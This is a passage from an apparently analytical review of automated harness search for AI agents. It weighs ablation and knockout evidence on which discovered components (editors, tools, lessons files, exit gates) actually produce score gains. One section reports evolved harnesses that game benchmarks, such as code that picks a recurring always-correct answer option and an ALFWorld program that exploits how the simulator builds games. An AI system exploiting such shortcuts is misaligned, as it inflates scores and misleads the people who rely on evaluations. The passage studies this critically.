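| Lessons file | Search | −0.067 | −0.049 |
| Middleware | Search | +0.046 | not present |
| Rewritten policies and prompts | Search | +0.038 | not present |
| State ledger | Seed | −0.011 | −0.088 (with gate and checkpoint) |
| Exit gate | Seed | +0.026 | +0.017 |
| Checkpoint | Seed | +0.007 | +0.019 |
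| Four blocking rules | Seed | not tested | +0.017 |

With the 4B model, the tools and the lessons file were the only components whose removal clearly lowered the score. The three tools look up coordinates when the normal query fails, check whether a plan is complete, and sort flights by time. The development score rose by 0.022, 0.039 and 0.023 in the rounds that introduced them. These gains total 0.084, which is close to the 0.071 lost when all three tools were removed together. Neither result shows whether the agent still needs each individual tool.

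With the 9B model, the search kept no tools. It proposed several, but the agent never called them. One, a hotel-location checker, scored 0.399 in the round where the search instead kept an edit to the lessons file that scored 0.379. An unused tool can affect the agent only through its description, so most of the checker's apparent advantage was probably luck.

Tian and colleagues conclude that components that give the agent new capabilities produce the gain, while those that enforce compliance mostly don't matter. The search-task results fit this conclusion, although the exit gate did matter on held-out tasks with the 4B model. On WebArena-Lite, removing the ledger, checkpoint and exit gate together from a finished harness lowered the score from 0.396 to 0.297. This loss exceeds the benchmark's noise threshold of 0.064, but removing the ledger may have caused all of it.

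The positive numbers for the 4B model may reflect a low reference score rather than harmful components. The reference was 0.264, but the same finished harness scored 0.292 and 0.301 in other sessions. If the true score that night was 0.29, removing the middleware or the rewrites would change it by no more than 0.02, while removing either the tools or the lessons would lower it by nearly 0.10. This correction is rough because scores drift between nights, but an error in the shared reference can't change the order of the components.

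### Skills and scripts in office tasks

Xu and colleagues' system improves the harness separately for each task, so the components vary from task to task. Their knockouts therefore removed a whole type of component from every harness at once. They ran Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode on WorkBuddy-Bench, with 40 coding, 35 web and 25 office tasks. A task's score is the percentage of automatic checks that its output passes. Averaged over the three domains, the improved harnesses scored 80.8, compared with 72.4 for the original.

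| Removed from the improved harnesses | Loss on code | Loss on web | Loss on office | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-related components | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Skills | 3.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Scripts | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| All improvements | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 8.4 |

Skills matter most on average, but scripts matter more for office tasks, many of which involve processing data files. The three average losses sum to 10.5 points, more than the joint gain of 8.4. This suggests some synergy, perhaps because some skills rely on scripts.

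Xu and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each knockout or how much the scores varied. In their main experiments, which used a smaller search budget, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. If each score here is also a mean of three runs, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The loss from removing skills would then be clear, the loss from removing scripts would be borderline, and the loss from removing prompts could easily be due to chance. If each score comes from a single run, even the skills result would be uncertain.

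The full score may also include an advantage unrelated to the removed components, because it comes from a procedure that produces several finished outputs for each task and has another agent choose one to submit. If the reduced harnesses each produced only one output, every loss in the table includes the benefit of that choice. Subtracting that benefit would leave the order of the losses the same, but the 1.5-point loss for prompts could disappear. A fair comparison would use a new run of the full harnesses without the final selection.

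### An evolved manual in a simulated emergency department

Yuan and colleagues' agent runs a six-hour shift in a simulated emergency department, with 12 patients in each batch. The agent uses Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4.1 grades each patient's care from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and disposition (where the patient goes next), and the overall score is the mean of the four grades.

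The baseline agent has a handwritten operating manual. A search rewrote it over ten iterations, using six batches of patients and holding out four. The full agent also has a library of clinical skills and three subagents, but people designed those, so the evolved manual is the only discovered component. Yuan and colleagues ran each configuration once per batch.

| Configuration | Six search batches | Four held-out batches | All ten |
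|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.81 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| Baseline + evolved manual | 4.08 | 3.82 | 3.98 |
| Baseline + skills library | 3.93 | 3.91 | 3.92 |
| Baseline + subagents | 3.76 | 3.97 | 3.84 |
| All three | 4.17 | 3.97 | 4.10 |

Across all ten batches, adding the evolved manual alone raised the overall score by 0.18. That gain isn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but the gains in critical actions (0.38) and timeliness (0.34) are. The knockout test compares the full agent with a version that has the same skills and subagents but the original manual. The full agent scored 0.12 higher (p = 0.36).

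The drop from 0.18 to 0.12 could reflect redundancy, because the search added 13 rows to the manual that link a patient's presentation to the right treatment, and the skills library already contains a similar table. But the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.13 for the knockout, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.38. The two tests are therefore compatible with the manual having the same effect in both settings.

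The results differ much more between the search batches and the held-out batches. Adding the manual alone produced a gain of 0.27 on the search batches and 0.04 on the held-out batches, where its knockout effect was only 0.02. Both tests suggest that the manual does little for new patients, although 48 patients are too few to rule out a useful effect.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the three components need one another, but the overall scores don't show this. The separate gains sum to 0.34, slightly more than the joint gain of 0.30. Their argument rests on three counts of particular failures, and two of these point towards redundancy instead:

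- In the baseline, the share of patients who leave with almost no treatment rises by 41 percentage points over the shift. The rise is 32 points with the manual alone, 18 with the skills, 16 with the subagents and 2 with all three. The separate reductions sum to 57 points, more than the joint reduction of 39.
- The share of correctly diagnosed patients who get no treatment for their disease falls from 19% to 7% with the manual alone. With all three components it is 9%.
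- The gap in timeliness between severe and other patients falls from 1.13 to 0.98 with the subagents alone and to 0.23 with all three. That pattern does fit synergy, but only 20 patients count as severe.

### Does one component usually carry the gain?

If the largest component effect is close to the next largest, the gain isn't concentrated in one component. For SmartWay, where the joint effect is a loss, the table lists the component with the largest loss first.

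| Agent or benchmark | Test | Joint effect | Largest part | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT, AFlow's edits | Add-one | +6.6 | Elevation deadband, +5.2 | Decision rules, −0.2 |
| MapGPT, KDLoop's edits | Add-one | +5.6 | Action concept, +5.7 | Stop gate, +0.3 |
| SmartWay, ADAS's edits | Add-one | −9.0 | Three-sample vote, −7.0 | Arrival critic, +1.0 |
| ExploreEQA, KDLoop's edits | Add-one | +3.3 | Answer prior, +2.0 | Sentinel prompt, +1.7 |
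| DeepPlanning, Qwen3.5-4B | Knockout | +0.104 | Three tools, 0.071 | Lessons file, 0.067 |
| WorkBuddy-Bench | Knockout | +8.4 | Skills, 5.3 | Scripts, 3.7 |
| Emergency department | Add-one | +0.30 | Evolved manual, +0.18 | Skills library, +0.12 |

A single component clearly dominates only in MapGPT and SmartWay, both tested by Zhou and colleagues. Their tests are the only ones here that consistently examine single edits. The "three tools" and "skills" in the other rows are groups, and the skills group covers different files for different tasks. A group is more likely than a single edit to contain something useful, so a few groups will often seem to account for a gain even when many small edits contribute to it. In Xu and colleagues' harnesses, skills and scripts make up about half of all edits, which may partly explain why removing them lowers performance more.

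The results suggest that many accepted components contribute little. In the MapGPT and SmartWay tests, four of the seven edits had effects of no more than one point or, for the history tags, a loss that could be due to chance. With Qwen3.5-4B, removing the search's middleware or its rewritten policies didn't lower the score. A developer could reasonably try removing such components as a group.

### Do tools and stored lessons beat prompt text?

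Several results suggest that tools, skills and memory matter more than prompts. Removing tools or lessons hurt the 4B agent, while removing rewritten policies and prompts didn't. Skills and scripts mattered more than prompts on WorkBuddy-Bench. When Lin and colleagues added one component at a time, memory and tools improved performance and the system prompt reduced it, but all of those effects were within the noise.

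The categories are much less distinct than their names suggest. A lessons file is text that the model reads, and Tian and colleagues' log lists edits to it under "prompts." A skill is also mostly text, but the agent loads it only when needed. The evolved manual in the emergency department is prompt text, and it improved critical actions more than the skills library did across all ten batches.

Memory edits don't always help either. MapGPT's history tags, which change what the agent remembers, had the worst effect of its five edits. The best MapGPT edits changed the observations the model receives, not its tools or lessons. Tian and colleagues credit most of the search gain on WebArena-Lite to a similar edit, which keeps the last two web pages in view instead of one. That estimate comes from the search history, not from a knockout.

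The useful components seem to resemble each other more in content than in type. They correct a misleading observation, supply a procedure the model lacks, or do a calculation it often gets wrong. There is less evidence that general rules and extra checks help. This interpretation is based on a small number of agents, and none of the experiments was designed to compare components of the same type with different content.

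### Why the results conflict

Whether a component has any failures to fix can depend on the model. Under the seed harness, Qwen3.5-4B delivered a usable plan on little more than half of the development tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B did so on about 97%. A tool that helps the agent finish a plan can therefore rescue many tasks for the smaller model but very few for the larger one. This may be why tools matter in one harness and are absent from the other, despite the same search procedure and benchmark.

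The seed agent matters in a similar way. Lin and colleagues saw a gain when they added memory to an agent that had none, while Zhou and colleagues saw a loss when they added history tags to a published agent that already guides its model with a map. These results are compatible because the second agent had less need for more stored information and more existing behaviour to disrupt.

The ledger results may disagree partly because the 9B knockout also removed the exit gate and the checkpoint. The 4B harness also had tools and middleware that the 9B harness lacked, and these may have partly replaced the ledger. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, since the 4B model had only two rollouts per task.

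The ranking of components can change with the choice of tasks, even within one study. In the emergency department, the evolved manual was the best single addition on the search batches but the weakest on the held-out batches, where the subagents came first. Zhou and colleagues ran their component tests only on held-out episodes, so their ranking is better evidence about new tasks than one based on the search tasks alone.

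Some of the conflict may come from comparing add-one tests with knockouts. But prompt text did poorly in both Lin and colleagues' add-one test and Xu and colleagues' knockout, so the type of test alone probably doesn't explain its weak results. However, the two studies tested different prompts in different agents. Among the discovered components in these four studies, only the lessons file for Qwen3.5-9B and the evolved manual have both add-one and knockout results.

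## When does most of the gain come from one simple fix?

One repair can account for most of a search's gain if the seed agent has a fault that hurts performance on many tasks. MapGPT's sensitivity to small differences in elevation was probably such a fault. In coding agents, the file editor is an obvious place to look for one, because nearly every task ends with a change to a file.

### How a file editor loses tasks

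The seed of the Darwin Gödel Machine has an editor that can change an existing file only by overwriting all of it. Suppose a task needs a one-line change in an 800-line file, with about ten tokens per line. The model has to write about 8,000 tokens, which includes copying 799 lines correctly. If it garbles one line in 10,000, about 8% of such edits will damage another part of the file.

The same editor also cuts off long output, so with long files the agent may have to supply lines that the editor never displayed. The agent can avoid this by using its other tool, the shell, whose description includes a command for printing a range of lines.

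With string replacement, the model doesn't have to copy the file. It supplies an old passage and a new one, and the program replaces the old one with the new one. The version that the search discovered returns an error unless the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. This check prevents changes in the wrong place, but it also makes the edit fail if the model gets one space wrong or quotes a common line such as `return None`, which may occur several times. The model then has to look at the file again and quote a longer passage, which uses up steps.

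Editing by line number requires no text matching, but each insertion renumbers the lines below it. A model working from an old listing can then change the wrong line. The programmer Can Bölük, who compared edit formats in 2026, tried labelling each line with a short code computed from its contents. The model uses these labels to refer to lines, and the editor rejects the change if a label no longer matches the line's contents.

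A syntax check addresses a different failure. If an edit drops a bracket, the check reports it at once, while the agent still has the change in view. Without the check, the agent may not notice the broken file until many steps later, if at all.

### What an editor is worth in a hand-built agent

Experiments on hand-built agents can isolate the editor's effect because people decide exactly what to change. The best-known early example is SWE-agent, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its editor replaces a range of lines, runs a syntax check and discards edits that introduce errors. Removing the syntax check lowered the agent's score on SWE-bench. Removing the edit command, so that the agent had to change files through the shell, lowered it further. Bölük found that changing only the edit format greatly changed the success rates of some models and had little effect on others.

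With recent models, the benefit of file tools seems to depend on the task. They raised mini-SWE-agent's score on ProgramBench by about four points. But on SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent without them did about as well as Claude Code, which has dedicated editing tools. A model that writes reliable shell commands may not need a special editor for small repairs but may still benefit from one when it builds a whole program.

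### The Darwin Gödel Machine's editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent has six changes in its lineage, and Zhang and colleagues print the code for each change.

| Change, in the order printed | What it does |
|---|---|
| Patch check | Rejects a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and allows up to three attempts |
| Line viewing | Displays a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file |
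| String replacement | Replaces the command that overwrote whole files |
| History summary | Condenses older messages when the conversation becomes too long for the model |
| Several candidates | Collects up to three valid solutions, runs existing tests on each and picks one |
| Record of attempts | Shows earlier solutions and their test results to later attempts, and uses a model's judgement only to break ties |

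The second and third changes concern the editor. In its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, where some of the researchers work, describes the editing tools and the ranking of several solutions as key innovations, but it does not report how much of the gain came from either.

The paper's ablations all change the search. None removes a discovered tool from the finished agent, so the editor's share of the 30-point gain is unknown.

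The closest evidence is a comparison of agents 6 and 24 from the archive, which both received finer editing. Agent 6 kept the old overwriting command and gained options for partial edits, while agent 24 had string replacement instead of the old command. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence that the way a feature is implemented matters.

Implementation may well explain part of the gap, since an agent that still has a bad command can keep using it. But the two scores come from different numbers of tasks. A score of 23.3% matches 14 successes in 60 tasks, while 40.5% matches 81 in 200 and isn't possible with 60. The agents may also have differed in other ways. Agent 24's string-replacement change matches the third change in the winning lineage, so it probably already had the patch check and line viewing.

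If agent 24 was in that lineage, the first three changes raised the score from 20.0% to 40.5%, and the last three added 9.5 points. The editor would then be a plausible source of a large gain, but so is the patch check. An agent that submits an empty solution always fails, and a second attempt could solve many such tasks without any improvement in editing.

Results with another model suggest that the seed had at least one serious fault. When the experimenters replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the seed scored 19.0%, no better than before, while the discovered agent scored 59.5%. The seed harness apparently kept the newer model from using its greater ability. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the improvement was much smaller, from 23.0% for the seed to 33.0% for the discovered agent.

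The missing knockout would be easy to build because both editor changes are in one file, `tools/edit.py`, and the other four changes are elsewhere. An experimenter could replace that file in the finished agent with the seed's version. The agent would still be able to edit files, so the drop in performance would measure the value of the editor improvements. Putting the evolved file into the seed would give the matching add-one test.

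Zhang and colleagues estimate $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, which scales to about $1,170 for 200, although the finished agent costs more to run than the seed. The whole search cost about $22,000. With one rollout per task on each side and a within-task variance of 0.08, the standard error of the drop would be about 2.8 points. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point drop, enough to tell whether the editor accounts for a large part of the gain. An exact repeat is no longer practical because Claude 3.5 Sonnet has been deprecated, so the experimenter would have to run both the full agent and the knockout with another model.

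### A different repair on Polyglot

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, with o3-mini attempting the tasks. The lineage that reached the higher score has four changes. The first lets the agent make up to three attempts and read the test output between them, though it never sees the results of the benchmark's hidden tests. The second adds line viewing, string replacement, insertion and undo to the editor. The third mostly corrects the new insertion command, which had put text before the specified line instead of after it. The fourth gives more detailed test reports.

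Editing probably matters less on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. Most Polyglot tasks require the agent to write a solution from scratch in a single short file, which it can reasonably do by overwriting the file. The repeated attempts with test output are a more likely source of the gain, but again no knockout test separates their effect from the editor's.

The gain almost disappears with other models. On the full benchmark, the discovered agent raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three more tasks for each. This suggests that the search mainly fixed something that hurt o3-mini in this harness and hardly affected the Claude models. That reading fits the small gains better than Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that the improvements generalize across models.

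Later searches from the same seed fit this reading. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes SIFT, a search in which a language-model judge compares pairs of candidate agents so that the search can choose promising ones before their benchmark runs finish. With o3-mini, the main run reached 35.1%, and three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. A version with a weaker judge reached 31.6%, and one with no judge reached 29.8%.

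Counting the original result, all seven searches ended between 29.8% and 35.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 32.0% in the unmodified seed. The searches may all have found a similar repair that brought o3-mini up to the level other models reach without it. They could also have reached similar scores through different changes. Settling the question would require comparing the winning agents' code and then running knockouts.

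### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA; Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) raises the same problem. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is a coding agent that edits its own source code, but it always builds on the best version so far. The tools it discovered include better file editors and tools that find a named function or class in the code.

As with any search history, SICA's scores show how much a new editor helped when it was added, not how much the finished agent depends on it. The same swap would measure that dependence by restoring the original editor and keeping the later tools.

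SICA's gain also depends on the setting. In a comparison on Polyglot with Qwen3-Coder-30B, Fu and colleagues report 25.1% for SICA, up from 20.0% for a base agent. In the same comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1% and SIFT 31.1%. SICA's gain of 5.1 points on 225 tasks is too small for several tools to have each contributed much.

### Two web pages instead of one

The clearest single-step gain in a search history comes from WebArena-Lite. The seed harness showed Qwen3.5-9B only the most recent full page. In round 10 of 13, the search changed this to the two most recent pages. The development score rose by 0.141 in total, from 0.234 to 0.375, and Tian and colleagues credit that edit with 0.12 of the rise, or about 85%.

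The change in failures suggests a plausible mechanism. An agent that no longer sees the previous page can lose track of what it just did and repeat the action. On 117 unseen tasks, the seed failed to return an answer in 237 of 468 rollouts, and 165 of those stopped after a repeated action or three actions that the program couldn't read. With the finished harness, 108 rollouts ended without an answer, 13 of them for those reasons. The share of answers that were correct hardly changed, from 47% to 44%.

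The other accepted edits had less opportunity to help. Three of the ten never ran, because a bug in the loop gave them the wrong round number. When the experimenters fixed the bug, the score fell from 0.396 to 0.375, a change within the noise.

Still, the figure of 85% is too precise. It comes from consecutive measurements during the search, and the seed scored 0.271 in a later measurement instead of 0.234. Relative to 0.271, the finished harness gained between 0.104 and 0.125 on the development tasks, depending on which of its two scores is used, so the page edit could account for the whole gain. On the unseen tasks, the whole harness gained 0.088, which is above the noise threshold, but there is no separate figure for the page edit.

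The edit may also depend on parts of the seed. In the knockout that removed the ledger, checkpoint and exit gate, the agent still saw two pages but scored only 0.297, close to the seed's 0.271. The second page may therefore help little without those components, but confirming this would require a score for an agent that lacks both the second page and those components.

Testing the finished harness with one page and the seed with two pages would give a much better estimate of the edit's contribution. Both tests require changing only how many pages the harness keeps.

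### A snapshot and a reliable shell

On Terminal-Bench 2, the best harness that Meta-Harness found also relies on one main addition. Before the model's first step, the harness inspects the computer on which the task will run and puts a snapshot of it in the prompt, including which files are present and which programming languages are installed. Without the snapshot, the agent has to spend its first few steps finding this out.

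This search started from a strong hand-built agent, so the gain that the snapshot could account for was limited. The snapshot's effect is also easier to isolate than that of most components, because the harness gathers the information once, before the agent starts work. A knockout test would remove the snapshot and let the agent explore for itself. If the snapshot helps by saving steps, it should help most on tasks where the agent runs out of steps or time.

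The SIFT experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.1 compares a simple repair with a more ambitious addition. The starting agent, using GPT-5-mini, solved an average of 26.0 of 89 tasks. In one search, the candidate that scored highest on the 50 search tasks had a new step that checked the agent's work against the instructions and retried if necessary, but this step was switched off by default. The candidate also had a rewritten shell tool that was described as keeping its state between commands but started afresh each time. Over three full evaluations, this candidate averaged 25.0 tasks.

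The best agent in the same search had scored one task lower on the search tasks but averaged 32.7 on the full benchmark. Its main change was a shell that actually kept its state, stopped commands that ran too long, cleaned up leftover processes and shortened long output. Prompt changes also encouraged at most two rounds of checking. The gain of 7.5 points over the starting agent is about three standard errors, assuming the same within-task variance as before.

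Fu and colleagues don't separate the shell from the prompt changes, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the shell. But the comparison shows why the most elaborate addition to a winning agent may not be the source of its gain. The judge model detected from the code alone that the self-checking step probably did nothing in a default run. A log of which code ran would also have shown this.

### The repaired-seed control

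A knockout can show that the finished agent depends on its editor, but not whether the seed needed anything else. The decisive control is to give the seed the simple fix by hand and compare it with the discovered agent. If $A_0$ is the seed, $f$ the fix and $A$ the discovered agent, the gain divides into two parts:

$$S(A) - S(A_0) = [S(A_0 + f) - S(A_0)] + [S(A) - S(A_0 + f)].$$

The first bracket is the gain from adding the fix to the seed. The second is the discovered agent's advantage over the seed with only that fix added.

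The experimenter then starts a new search from the repaired seed, with the same budget as the original. This is necessary because the original search may have used most of its budget finding the repair. The following invented results show how to interpret the two comparisons together.

| Invented case | Seed | Repaired seed | Discovered agent | New search from repaired seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
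| The fix explains nearly everything | 20 | 48 | 50 | 49 |
| Other discoveries matter | 20 | 30 | 50 | 51 |
| The fix prepares the way for more | 20 | 48 | 50 | 62 |

In the first case, a developer could add the fix and skip the search. In the second, the fix is worth having but the search contributes much more. In the third, the original search added little beyond the fix, but a search that starts with the fix finds substantial further gains. The first comparison alone isn't enough to tell the third case from the first.

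The hand-written fix should be a standard version of the feature, such as an ordinary string-replacement editor, because copying the search's own code would also copy any tuning to the benchmark. Agents 6 and 24 suggest that the quality of the fix matters too, so if one hand-written editor fails to help, the experimenter should try another before concluding that editing wasn't the problem.

All four agents need new rollouts on held-out tasks. Luck may have a large effect on where a search ends, so the experimenter should run several searches from each seed. That would be expensive with the original Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, but much cheaper on Polyglot. Fu and colleagues report that searches with o3-mini from the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed cost about $87 to $150 each. Three searches from the original seed and three from a repaired one would therefore cost less than $1,000, excluding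 the final evaluations.

The add-one tests on MapGPT cover the first half of this control, since adding the elevation edit to the seed produced nearly the full gain. Zhou and colleagues didn't restart the search from that improved seed, so a new search might have found further gains.

Tian and colleagues came close to running the full control by accident. They tested the small model MiniCPM5-2B on DeepPlanning, where it scored 0.047 in the benchmark's official agent, 0.106 in their hand-built seed harness, and 0.110 after five rounds of search. People had already made the improvements that mattered for this model, and the search added nothing measurable. If the search had started from the official agent and found similar improvements, the paper could have reported that the search more than doubled the score.

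### Is finding a simple fix still a discovery?

A defender of design search can reply that the search deserves credit even if a person could have written the same fix in an hour. The person would first have to know what to fix, and many good repairs look obvious only afterwards. The search found the problem by reading records of failures, then wrote and tested a repair that developers can now reuse.

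Variants of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest that a search won't necessarily find an available fix or use it well. They all began with the same seed and could all have improved its editor, but their SWE-bench scores differed widely. The full search reached 50.0%. A variant that always built on its highest-scoring agent reached 39.7%, one whose modifying agent never improved reached 39.0%, and one without an archive reached 23.0%. The evidence is limited because the comparison appears to rest on one run of each variant. The variants that scored 39.7% and 39.0% also stopped close to agent 24's 40.5%, so they may have found a similar editor and missed the later changes.

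The seed's fault was fairly easy to spot. The description of its editor states that it doesn't support partial edits or partial viewing. At each step, a model receives the agent's code, the log of a failed task, and instructions that suggest better tools as one kind of improvement. String replacement was already common in hand-built agents. OpenHands, a hand-built agent, scored 51.0% with the same model on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the search reached the level of existing designs but did not exceed it.

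The reply is therefore right that a search can find and implement standard improvements without a person choosing them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine shows. This is useful where no good hand-built agent exists. But the result doesn't show that the search would improve an agent that already has those features. A developer with a modern coding agent needs evidence of that, which requires running the search from a repaired seed.

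### Why researchers choose weak or minimal seeds

Zhang and colleagues say they kept their seed agent lightweight so that self-improvement would be easy to see. That is sensible for a first demonstration, but it also makes the gain larger than it would be from a well-equipped agent. The reported gain therefore depends on how far the seed is from ordinary practice as well as on the quality of the search. Expressing the gain as a ratio exaggerates this dependence. The discovered Polyglot agent more than doubles o3-mini's score but raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by only 4% in relative terms.

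Lin and colleagues chose their shell-only seed for a different reason, to keep the search's contribution separate from earlier human work. But a minimal seed can still perform well. Theirs solved 69.7% of Terminal-Bench 2, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed, which had a shell and an editor, solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks. These figures come from different models and benchmarks, so they don't rank the harnesses, but they do show that the number of tools is a poor guide to how much an easy repair could add. A capable model with a plain shell can write its own commands for partial edits, and a second tool that handles files badly may even make it less likely to do so.

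The best design therefore runs the search from two seeds. A minimal agent shows which components the search can produce, while a sound hand-built agent shows whether the search can improve on ordinary engineering. The gain over the hand-built agent is likely to be smaller and harder to measure. In Liu and Han's comparison of established coding harnesses, switching harness changed no more outcomes than a rerun did, which suggests that little may be left to gain on a familiar benchmark once the basic parts work.

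## What can a knockout not show about a gain?

A knockout drop that exceeds the noise shows that the agent's score depends on the component, with that model and on those tasks, but it doesn't show why. In one evolved harness for a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, a shortcut that matches the text of one answer option accounts for about 70 points of accuracy without doing any mathematics. A component can also raise the score just by making the model work longer, or by supplying information that the agent wouldn't have in real use. A knockout shows a large drop in all of these cases, so each possibility needs a further test.

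### Dividing a gain by its source

The mathematics example comes from *Harness-Delta Attribution* (HDA; Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which divides the gain of an evolved harness $\hat{H}$ over its seed $H_0$ into three parts. HDA first tests whether the gain on the search tasks is statistically significant and stops if it isn't. An analysis agent then builds two control versions, and a person reviews both.

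One control, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$, is the seed with as much computation per task as the evolved harness uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls, the seed might attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote. The other control, $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$, is the evolved harness with every detected shortcut switched off and everything else unchanged. The gain is then

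$$S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0) = \underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)}_{T} + \underbrace{S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{G} + \underbrace{S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})}_{O}.$$

$T$ is the gain from extra computation, $O$ is the gain from overfitting, and $G$ is the remainder, which may include real improvements. $O$ is a knockout effect, but HDA adds a judgement about which components exploit the benchmark, so a large drop can count against a harness instead of for it.

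The three parts form a path from the seed to the evolved harness, with the computation first, then the other edits, then the shortcuts. On any such path, the order affects how much credit each part gets. If a sound edit and a shortcut would each make the same failed task succeed, the sound edit gets the credit because it comes first.

The analysis agent may miss some shortcuts, so Ding and colleagues treat $O$ as a lower bound on overfitting and $G$ as an upper bound on improvement that would carry over to other tasks. These bounds assume that the agent and the reviewer don't mistake a useful rule for a shortcut.

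### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark. The methods were Meta-Harness, Lin and colleagues' search, and SkillOpt, which edits only a skill document. They used 11 models, nine Qwen and two Claude.

In 21 of the 25 settings, the gain on the search tasks was significant. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain in those settings and extra computation explained 14%. Together they explained more than half of the gain in 14 settings. Averaging the results separately for each benchmark gives a very different picture:

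| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings. If each benchmark had equal weight, overfitting would explain 44% of the gain and computation 22%. The overall averages are therefore unreliable for coding agents, for which HDA found little overfitting.

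On LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions include the same option, which states that one of the other options is correct but a stronger result can be proven. It is the right answer every time. All three search methods found this pattern. Meta-Harness produced code that selects the option before calling the model, SkillOpt made it the default in its skill document, and Lin and colleagues' search added a rule to the system prompt.

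Held-out questions don't expose this shortcut, because 53 of the 124 contain the same option and it is always correct in those too. With the harness that Meta-Harness evolved for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the agent answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71. A knockout on the held-out questions would still show a large drop in accuracy. To detect the shortcut, the experimenter has to score questions with and without that option separately, or use questions from another source.

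The ALFWorld harness for the same model grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and stopped calling the language model, so removing the model would not change its results. It relies instead on a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for jobs such as cooling something in the fridge. The program succeeded in every game used in the search and in 93.3% of held-out games, which included task types not used in the search.

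Ding and colleagues call this overfitting because the program relies on how the simulator constructs its games. They suggest that Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the harness, already knew the benchmark. They use "overfitting" more broadly than usual, since the gain holds on unseen games. Whether the program is a good solution depends on the aim, which an ALFWorld score cannot determine. It could reasonably be considered excellent if the aim is only to win ALFWorld games, but it is a bad solution if the aim is an agent that can handle an unfamiliar home.

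### When new tasks change the result

On SWE-bench Verified, HDA assigned the whole gain of two harnesses to the remainder, but both scored below their seeds on 50 held-out tasks. Their gains on the 48 search tasks were only four and six tasks. Selection optimism may explain part of those gains, and when HDA detects neither shortcuts nor extra computation, it counts any gain from luck in the remainder.

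Ding and colleagues compared gains during search with gains on held-out tasks. In the 15 settings outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 and less than half as large in eight. The evolved harness did worse than the seed in four. They also tried choosing the final Meta-Harness candidate by its score on separate validation tasks, which improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 settings and lowered it in six. Choosing by validation score therefore helps but doesn't replace a final test on new tasks.

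A knockout on the search tasks can also fail to show that a component helps on new tasks. The Qwen3.5-4B harness of Tian and colleagues has an exit gate, which checks the agent's work before the agent may finish. Removing the gate raised the score by 0.026 on the development tasks but lowered it by 0.077 on the held-out tasks, from 0.314 to 0.237. The share of held-out tasks with a delivered plan also fell, from 88% to 73%.

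The two effects differ by 0.103, with a standard error of about 0.03 from variation between rollouts. Drift between sessions is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would probably shift both sets of scores in the same direction. The gate may matter more on the held-out tasks because the search had adapted the rest of the harness to the development tasks, leaving fewer unfinished plans for the gate to catch there. This is speculative, and the two sets of tasks may just differ. A developer who deleted the gate after seeing only the development result would have made the agent worse.

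Although the gate came with the seed, the same check applies to components that the search discovered. The experimenter should repeat each important knockout on held-out tasks, and preferably also on a benchmark that other people built in a different way.

### Evolved harnesses against repeated attempts

A search spends many rollouts on its tasks, and a simpler method could spend them on repeated attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared these uses of the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the 89-task benchmark. They tested four methods with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, starting from the same shell-only harness and allowing five rollouts per task:

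- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and selects one.
- Sequential refinement makes each attempt after reading a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution revises one harness for all tasks over five rounds, using Lin and colleagues' method without the part that looks for ideas in outside sources.
- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

In one experiment, the agents never saw the benchmark's tests, so the model had to judge its own work. In another, the methods could use the test results for feedback and to recognize a successful attempt. The table gives averages over the three models.

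| Method | Score without tests | Solved within five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

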